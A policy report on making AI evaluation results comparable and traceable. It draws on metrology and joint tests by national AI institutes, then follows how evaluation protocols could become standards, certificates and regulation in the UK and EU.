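Real comparisons follow the same logic, but usually compare each result with a reference value calculated from all of them. C now has to look for a fault, although A and B could both be wrong for the same reason. If C had stated an uncertainty of ±0.30 mg, the same result would have agreed with both of the others. Any laboratory can pass by stating a large uncertainty, but its customers can see that uncertainty in the database and choose another laboratory.

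### The AI institutes' joint tests

Government AI institutes began something similar in November 2024. Their network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the members gave it a new mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI chairs the network.

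The network has published three joint exercises, and two of its members ran another in 2026:

| Date | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Handling harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
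| July 2025 | Unnamed | Agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages, plus hacking | Singapore (fraud and leaks); UK, EU and Australia (hacking) |
| June 2026 | Three, unnamed | Agents: data leaks in 12 everyday tasks | Singapore, South Korea |

The pilot came closest to the way laboratories compare measurements of the same physical weight. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that three teams gave the same open-weight model the same mathematics problems from GSM8K and got scores that differed by more than 5 percentage points. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the difference to the software that extracts the final answer from the model's text and the limit on how much the model could write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% ± 0.6 for the UK and 96.4% ± 0.5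 for the US.

This exposed real faults, but the teams could see each other's scores while they looked for the faults. A team that knows its score is low will search for errors that lowered it and may miss any that raised it.

The published margins also don't help much in judging whether the results agree. They match the simple standard error for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, but all three teams used the same questions, so that error can't explain why the UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points, or about 21 questions. A difference in method is more likely, since the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight worked examples in their prompts and their corrected scores were only 0.2 points apart.

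On a reading test called SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The model scored 73.3 with the UK's prompts, 77.5 with Singapore's and 82.7 with those from the US. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions. Fixing bugs should not make these scores equal, because the teams were measuring different things. The UK measured how well the model does with basic instructions, while the US measured how well it does after an expert has improved them.

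In the next two exercises, the members mostly divided the work instead of duplicating it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined every member's role and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, annotated answers and later designed tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. Dividing the work is an efficient way to cover many languages, but a laboratory that only annotates answers hasn't shown that it could reproduce the test.

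Human markers also disagreed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February 2025 exercise, in which a model gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection. The French marker thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, but the English marker did not. Another prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation. The Canadian team pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016 but lasts until the end of 2035 in the UK, so laboratories in the two countries could mark the same answer differently and both be right.

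### Singapore and South Korea test the same agents

The 2026 exercise is the best evidence so far on whether two countries can reproduce a test of AI agents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two institutes tested three models on 12 tasks, such as welcoming new employees by email without revealing their predecessors' passwords. Each institute designed six of the tasks. They used the same scoring criteria and AI judge but built their testing software separately. Each model attempted each task ten times in each country.

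A run counted as a full success only if the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety. The margins below are twice the simple standard error (*k* = 2), based on the 52 to 60 runs behind each score.

| Tasks | Model | Singapore's result | Korea's result | Difference (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 1.7 | ±13 |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 23.3 | ±18 |
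| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 3.3 | ±16 |
| Designed by Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 1.4 | ±15 |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 4.7 | ±18 |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 0.9 | ±15 |

Five of the six pairs agree, which is encouraging for such complicated tests, although margins this wide could hide sizeable differences. The exception is Model B's results on the Singaporean tasks. A buyer who read only Singapore's results would think B was far ahead of its rivals, but Korea's show a much smaller lead.

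The gap is in correctness. B met 91.3% of the individual correctness criteria in Singapore and 85.6% in Korea, but it met every safety criterion in at least 98% of runs in both countries. Each task had about five correctness criteria, and a run failed if B missed any of them, so a gap of about 6 points per criterion became a gap of 23 points per run.

Baek and colleagues treat the variation as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce results with independently built software, and do not trace it to one cause. Several differences in setup may have contributed. Singapore's agents talked directly to a simulated user, while Korea's had to call the user as a tool. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages, and these limits aren't equivalent because one step can involve several messages.

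Reporting rules also affect the scores. On the Korean tasks, Singapore left out 17 runs that had hit its limit, while Korea left out none. If those 17 runs count as failures, Singapore's scores become 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, all within 2 points of Korea's. A protocol that specified how to treat unfinished runs would have removed this difference.

### What could replace the steel weight?

A comparison needs something that stays the same from one laboratory to the next. For AI, there are four main candidates.

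Laboratories can test a fixed model version by downloading the same open-weight model and checking that their files are identical. But their results may also depend on how they run it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes lists hardware, hosting and quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory) among the choices that may change a score. Closed models are harder to compare, because a laboratory reaches them over the internet and has to trust the developer not to change anything during the comparison. Open models avoid that problem, but after a year or two few people may still be using the chosen one.

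A **reference dataset** resembles the certified samples that chemists use, such as a bottle of blood serum with a known cholesterol level. Unlike serum, which is used up, a dataset becomes less reliable when its questions leak into training data. Keeping it secret slows this down but stops outsiders from checking it for mistakes. Any mistake in a shared dataset also affects every laboratory that uses it. In the July 2025 exercise, one hacking task told agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py". *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Every laboratory using that task could have agreed on a score that was too low.

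Common test software, such as AISI's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, would remove many accidental differences between laboratories, but it would also hide errors they share. If all three teams in the pilot had used Singapore's original software and settings, they would probably all have scored about 90% and had no reason to look for a fault. Laboratories that share software should therefore occasionally check it against an independently written version.

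Laboratories using a **reference procedure** follow the same agreed steps but can choose their own software. It is hard to know which steps to fix. In the hacking tests, raising the temperature (the randomness setting) reduced one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's. (The report's final list of recommendations swaps the two models.) Seah and colleagues suspect the difference was due to two other settings, which had limited the less affected model to its more likely words. A procedure that fixed only the temperature would therefore not have controlled the randomness.

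A good comparison would probably give each laboratory the same version of an open model, the same dataset and the same detailed procedure, and let it write its own software. The network has started on the procedure. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network marked the completion of its first best-practice guidance at a 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers test settings, scoring, record-keeping and how to get the best performance from a model. Canada's institute also argued for publishing as much about each evaluation as possible, apart from details that could help attackers or contaminate future tests.

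### Is any AI result traceable?

No laboratory can yet offer a result for an AI system's accuracy, fairness or safety that is traceable in the strict sense. Measurements of a model's electricity use and response time can be traceable, because laboratories can make them with instruments calibrated against national standards. If a smartwatch estimates blood pressure, its errors can be traceable too, because the cuff that provides the correct reading has a calibration certificate.

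The hard part of scoring a test is deciding which answers are correct, not counting them. Two institutes that disagree about a weight can go back to the definition of the kilogram, but when Singapore got 58% and Korea got 35%, there was no better measurement to show which was closer.

Laboratories measuring AI could follow the example of hardness testing. The official definition of traceability allows the reference to be an agreed procedure, so hardness results can be traceable even though hardness has no natural unit. National institutes maintain reference machines, calibrate their force and the shape of their diamond tips, and use them to certify steel blocks. A factory then tests a certified block to check its own machine.

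In an AI version, several institutes might run an agreed protocol on a fixed open-weight model, compare their results and certify a score with its uncertainty. Any other laboratory would then run the protocol on that model before testing a product. If the certified score is 96% ± 1 and the laboratory gets 90%, it knows that something is wrong with its set-up. With this check, Singapore would have noticed its problem in the pilot without seeing the other teams' results. The check would be less useful for products very unlike the certified model, and it would not show whether the protocol measures something worthwhile. Still, a small centre could manage it, and it would be much closer to traceability than a record of where a dataset came from.

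### What other measurement institutes are doing

In the United States, NIST does the work that Britain splits between NPL and AISI. It is the national metrology institute and also contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI concentrates on advanced commercial models and national security, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmarks that CAISI had released by February 2026. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in the 2024 financial year, which was about £8 million, or three times what NPL's Centre receives in a year.

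American support for the network has conditions. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting but said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (CAISI, 2026). The US did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, although the teams used CAISI's version of one of the hacking tests. Countries accept each other's measurements of weight partly because no country gains much from a heavier kilogram. An AI test method can make one country's companies look better than another's, so agreement may be harder to reach even when the science is sound.

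France's metrology institute, LNE, has gone further into certification than NPL. In 2021 it launched a certificate for the processes companies use to develop and maintain AI. It is also one of four public bodies that make up INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the French government set up in early 2025. Through INESIA, LNE has a direct route into the network, whereas NPL does not.

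In 2020 Germany's PTB helped publish something closer to a reference material, a collection of more than 21,000 heart recordings called PTB-XL. It comes with a recommended split between training and test data so that researchers can compare their results. Such data age, and these recordings date from 1989 to 1996.

The BIPM would be the natural organiser of an AI comparison among metrology institutes, but it does not appear to have announced one. Its closest work is on data. According to NPL, Paul Duncan, who spoke about protocols at the Centre's launch, co-chairs a BIPM task group that aims to standardise how metrologists handle data quality. LNE, PTB and the BIPM don't appear to publish separate AI budgets, so their spending is hard to compare with the Centre's.

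### What the Centre has said about international standards

The Centre has publicly committed to little more than the general aims of global testing standards and comparable methods. NPL lists developing international standards among the responsibilities of Ana Alania, who manages its AI programme. It has not announced a comparison with a foreign laboratory or said which results it wants other countries to recognise.

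NPL could start with a small comparison, asking NIST, LNE and PTB to run 500 questions on one open-weight model. Each laboratory would use its own software and submit its scores and uncertainty budget before seeing the others'. The computing would cost little, and most of the work would go into writing the protocol. AISI could then bring in the network's other members, including those that have so far mainly translated tasks and marked answers.

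## How would the Centre's methods reach the firms that build and buy AI?

Few hospital managers would read a protocol for testing a medical chatbot, even if NPL and its foreign counterparts agreed on one. They are more likely to look for a certificate or a sentence to paste into a contract. Turning a protocol into a certificate requires standards committees, certifiers and an accreditation body, and NPL controls only the protocol.

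### From protocol to certificate

If NPL finishes a protocol for measuring how often a chatbot tells users to get urgent help in an emergency, it can publish the protocol without anyone's permission.

To turn a method into a written standard, NPL has to persuade a committee. BSI runs the UK's committee on AI, whose members come from companies, universities and public bodies. BSI also represents the UK on the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where experts from other countries would redraft NPL's text. A near-final draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. To win enough votes, the committee might cut a requirement for 100 patient cases to 30 because companies in several countries found it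 too expensive. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

A certifier then designs a scheme around the standard, and someone has to choose a pass mark. Suppose the mark is 75% and a chatbot scores 80% ± 7 points, the uncertainty in the earlier budget. The chatbot passes if the certifier looks only at the score. But there is roughly an 8% chance that the true value is below 75%, and a certifier that wanted the whole range above the mark would fail the chatbot unless it scored at least 82%. Metrologists call each of these policies a decision rule. NPL can work out what each rule implies, but choosing one means deciding whether patients or developers bear the risk of a mistake.

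UKAS then assesses the certifier, and after that somebody still has to ask for the certificate.

| Step | Who decides | Usual time | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | NPL | Perhaps one or two years | NPL has given a talk on protocols but does not appear to have published one |
| Written standard | Committees at BSI, or at ISO and IEC | About three years for an international standard | Standards exist for managing AI and for testing biometrics |
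| Certification scheme | The certifier | Probably months | BSI launched three schemes in October |
| Accreditation | UKAS | At least 16 months for the first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | BSI has it for certifying AI management systems, and has accreditation for assessing biometric systems under EU law |
| Demand | Buyers, regulators or Parliament | No fixed time | Few of them require a certificate |

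ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, shows how long accreditation can take. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. UKAS was developing accreditation for it by July 2024, according to the British Measurement and Testing Association (BMTA). BSI announced its accreditation on 25 November 2025, as ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) shows. So it took 23 months to get from a published standard to an accredited certifier.

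At that pace, a protocol that NPL finished in March 2027 would become an international standard in March 2030, the month the Centre's contract ends. The first accredited certifier would follow in about February 2032. By then the chatbots in NPL's original trials would be obsolete. International standardisation therefore suits the parts of a protocol that don't go out of date, such as how to sample cases or count unfinished runs. The test questions would have to go in a separate document that NPL could update.

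BSI can publish a fast-track specification sooner, in about a year. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for test laboratories, is faster still. The standard recommends methods from reputable technical organisations as well as from standards bodies, so a laboratory could ask UKAS to accredit it for NPL's protocol without a committee vote. The laboratory would have to evaluate the uncertainty of its results and check them against other laboratories', the two practices the Centre most wants to spread. Foreign regulators would have less reason to accept the results, but NPL could find out whether the protocol works commercially before spending three years in committee.

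NPL can also already find people to comment on a draft through the AI Standards Hub, which it has run since 2022 with BSI and the project's lead, the Alan Turing Institute. The Hub cannot approve standards, but it keeps a searchable library of AI standards and offers training and events for people who want to use them or help write them.

### Certifying a company and measuring its product

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company is run, while NPL's methods are for measuring what an AI system does. To award the certificate, an auditor reads policies, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company has assessed the risks of its AI, put someone in charge of them and followed its own procedures.

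Suppose a chatbot developer's procedure is to test every release on 500 questions and have a manager sign the result. The auditor picks five releases and finds a signed report for each. The developer could pass the audit even if the questions were too easy or the answers had leaked into the training data. A good auditor might notice either problem, but wouldn't normally rerun the test.

The certificate is still useful because a test result covers one version of a system, and the next version may arrive in two months. No laboratory will test every release of every product, so a buyer benefits from knowing that the developer does its own tests and acts on bad results.

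ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to use measurement methods that give valid results, but leaves the choice of methods to the company. An auditor could ask why a developer thinks its test is valid, and a developer that had followed an NPL protocol would have a good answer. This may be the quickest way for the Centre's methods to enter ordinary business practice because it requires no new standard, though it does require auditors who understand AI tests well enough to ask the question.

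The competence of AI auditors is a current problem. BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers when the big accountancy firms were launching AI audits, according to National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*. BSI responded with ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that certify AI management systems. On the news site DIGIT, Quinn quotes BSI's digital director, who expected the standard to help customers and investors tell credible AI governance from unchecked claims.

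Accreditation addresses the same problem. UKAS formed a technical committee to define good certification, and sent assessors to watch certifiers' auditors at work in the UK, the US, China and India. In September 2025 seven certifiers, including BSI, were close to finishing the process and another 12 were applying. That should give buyers some choice, which matters because BSI both publishes standards and sells certification against them. If those roles conflicted, a customer with only one accredited certifier to choose from would have little protection. UKAS confirmed that BSI has the competence, impartiality and consistency needed to certify organisations, but did not confirm that it can measure a chatbot.

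In October 2026 BSI launched three AI assurance schemes, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026). They cover high-risk biometric systems, the performance of large language models, and risk management for AI products. BSI offers independent testing of language models that customers have adapted, using measurable criteria for quality, safety and fitness for purpose. It lists this testing separately from ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

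Services like these could be the first to use an NPL protocol. BSI can change its own scheme without asking ISO, and it already works with NPL on the Hub. Until assessors share a protocol, a hospital comparing a BSI report on one chatbot with a rival assessor's report on another won't know whether the scores differ because of the products or the tests. Singapore and South Korea had the same problem with their agents.

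### Schools may get there first

The Department for Education wants to certify educational software in England, including AI products. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, described the plan on 10 November, the day the Centre launched. The department would run the scheme itself, covering products such as pupil record systems and filters that block harmful websites. Ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few suppliers volunteer. The plan followed a report in which the data protection regulator found recurring gaps in how suppliers complied with the law.

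The department would write the requirements, run the certification and perhaps create the demand, jobs usually split between different bodies. Combining them is faster, but it would leave nobody independent of the department to notice if the tests were poor.

In evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute criticised existing school schemes for relying heavily on suppliers' own documents and policy statements, with little independent checking of how the software behaves. The new scheme could have the same weakness, because collecting documents is much cheaper than testing hundreds of products.

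Some of the testing would be simple. An assessor can give a filter 1,000 harmful pages and 1,000 harmless ones and count its mistakes, and NPL could specify how to choose the pages and how often to replace them. Other requirements are much harder to measure. In January 2026 the government added cognitive development to its safety standards for AI in schools, *Generative AI* (2025). To test whether a homework chatbot weakens children's thinking, researchers would need to follow pupils for months and compare those who used it with those who didn't. A certifier that can't do this would have to measure something easier, such as how often the chatbot gives hints before revealing an answer. Someone would then need to show that the hints help.

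The Department for Education is still consulting on the scheme, so the Centre has a chance to influence it before the department settles its methods. NPL does not appear to have announced any role in the scheme.

### A profession of AI assurers

Certificates for companies and products still depend on the people who check them. In its roadmap, the government promised a consortium to turn AI assurance into a profession, and Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported its launch on 9 June. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the consortium.

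According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium's tasks for its first year are to write a voluntary code of ethics for practitioners, describe the skills that different assurance jobs require, and map the data and other information that assurers need from their clients. Professional certification would come later, probably starting with AI auditors. techUK leads a group that represents industry, while NPL and the AI Security Institute (AISI) are responsible for innovation and measurement.

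The work on information may matter most to the Centre, because a protocol is of little use if the developer won't supply the information it requires. An assurer can measure a chatbot's urgent-care score with ordinary access, but needs the training data, or at least a search of it, to rule out contamination properly. If the consortium agreed on a few levels of access, NPL could write a version of each protocol for each level and state how much the uncertainty grows when the assurer has less access. Developers would then have a reason to grant more access, because their results would be more precise.

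A voluntary code of ethics is weaker. Doctors and solicitors take their codes seriously partly because they can lose the right to practise, whereas anyone can call themselves an AI assurer. The code could gain some force if BCS later required people to follow it in order to hold a certificate that employers wanted. The skills framework could help sooner. Assurance firms have complained that they can't find suitable staff, and an employer can check in an interview for a skill such as calculating the uncertainty of a test score.

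### Who would ask for the certificate?

No UK law obliges most AI developers to have their systems tested, which is the main objection to the whole chain. Developers can avoid testing if their product is bad, and may not think the certificate is worth the money even if it is good.

Voluntary testing might work anyway, according to an argument that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out separately in 1981. Suppose four developers have chatbots that would score 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. If no developer publishes a score, buyers assume each chatbot would score the average, 80%. The developer with 95% therefore gains by publishing. Buyers then assume the other three average 75%, so the developer with 85% publishes too. The remaining two average 70%, so the developer with 75% also publishes. Everyone can then infer that the developer that hasn't published has the worst chatbot.

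For the Centre's methods to reach firms, testing must be cheap, buyers must trust the test, and buyers must treat a missing score as a bad sign. NPL can help with the first two. The third is doubtful, because attendees at the Glasgow workshop complained of low demand, and buyers such as hospitals won't notice a missing score if they never ask for one.

techUK is more optimistic. It says investors now require evidence of assurance before they put money into a company, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. It gives no figures for any of these, and its members include companies that sell assurance. Still, each of them has a plausible motive.

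Insurers have the best reason to care whether a test is valid, because they lose money if it isn't. But before offering a discount for a high urgent-care score, an insurer would need to know that high-scoring chatbots lead to fewer claims, and AI products have a short claims history. Investors mostly want to avoid a scandal, so a management certificate may satisfy them. Public buyers can act without waiting for more evidence. If the health service refused to buy a medical chatbot without an accredited test result, developers would get one, even if no law required it.

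The Centre's methods may spread much as Cyber Essentials has. This government-backed scheme for basic computer security began in 2014 and covers five protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. The government soon made it compulsory for suppliers bidding for certain contracts that involve sensitive or personal information, but it is voluntary for everyone else. In the government's 2024 Cyber Security Breaches Survey, only about 3% of businesses said they followed it and 12% had heard of it.

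Cyber Essentials may well work for the firms that use it. The government reports that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference probably arises because firms that seek a certificate are likely to be careful in other ways. But the scheme's cost starts at a few hundred pounds, so it would be worth paying even if only a small part of the difference were due to the controls.

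Cyber Essentials also comes in two levels. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an assessor marks it. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the company's computers. Most certificates are for the basic level, presumably because it is cheaper and buyers accept it. AI assurance could easily follow the same pattern, with many companies holding management certificates and few paying for measurements. Buyers who want measurements will have to request them specifically.

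AI is also harder to cover with a single scheme. The same five protections suit both a bakery and a law firm, but a test for AI that reads chest X-rays is useless for recruitment software, so each new protocol would need a separate set of buyers.

### European rules for British exporters

A British company that sells AI in the European Union has to follow the EU's AI Act, even though the UK has no equivalent. The Act puts duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for recruitment. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

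The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the European Commission is supposed to encourage methods of measuring these in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities. The EU's own metrology institutes, such as LNE and PTB, are the obvious candidates for that work, but NPL could contribute through BSI, which remained a member of the European standards organisations after Brexit.

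The standards that support the Act are called harmonised standards. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume it meets the matching part of the law unless they find otherwise. In July 2026 BSI published the UK edition of a standard written for this purpose, BS EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that developers of high-risk AI must have. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) promises companies this presumption. Legally, they get it only once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a step the announcement doesn't mention.

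BS EN 18286 is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 because it deals with what the Act requires of high-risk systems, but it too is a management standard. A method from NPL would be most useful in the standards on accuracy and robustness, which the Commission has also requested.

Even in the EU, developers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment. Outsiders mainly assess biometric systems, and products such as medical devices that already needed an outside assessment. Sims reports in Security Matters magazine that BSI is accredited to assess biometric systems for remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by physical or behavioural traits. The Act therefore gives exporters a strong reason to measure their systems well, but a weaker reason to pay somebody else to do it.

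### The argument over mandatory testing

On 6 December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a law requiring independent tests of the most advanced models. He told the BBC that dealing with AI was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His department appears to sponsor the Centre, so his view affects how much pressure companies will feel to use its methods.

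Reynolds worried mainly about access to the most advanced models, which American companies develop first and Chinese companies develop after a delay. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying it "would be counterproductive" if a British law led those companies to withhold their models. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) also reports his argument that a law in one country can achieve little when the developers are elsewhere.

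The September dispute over Mythos 5.1 partly supports him, because it showed how easily access can be lost. But Britain lost it without having passed any law, so avoiding regulation doesn't guarantee access.

People who want a law can also point to Labour's 2024 manifesto, which promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the campaign group ControlAI's call for binding rules. Reynolds was also speaking after a week in which both MI6 and the prime minister had warned about AI (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). If the danger is that serious, critics can reasonably ask why testing should depend on the developers' consent.

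Their best evidence is the EU. The AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and the leading American companies still sell there. But leaving the EU market would cost a company far more than leaving the UK's, because the EU has over six times as many people, and the Act doesn't generally make those developers wait for outside approval before release. Even so, the EU example suggests that a modest British requirement, such as publishing test results with their uncertainty, would be unlikely to drive companies away.

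For now, Reynolds prefers to rely on the regulators of each sector, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). This suits the Centre because a regulator that already has legal powers can name a test method in its guidance without waiting for Parliament. For medical devices, ministers can also "designate" a written standard, which gives manufacturers in Great Britain a presumption much like the European one. An urgent-care protocol could therefore become nearly compulsory for medical chatbots that count as devices, while recruitment software, which has no regulator of its own, goes untested.

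His worry about access doesn't apply to most of these products. A rule that recruitment software must pass a bias test before an employer uses it would apply to whoever sells the software in Britain, and wouldn't require OpenAI or Anthropic to submit an unreleased model.

The government has accepted this reasoning in one case. Its planned law on police face recognition would require independent bias testing, even though the software comes from foreign companies. Face recognition already has an international testing standard and a BSI scheme, and NPL has years of practice in testing it. If the law passes, face recognition will be the first use of AI in Britain with every part of this system in place, including a customer who has to ask for the test results.
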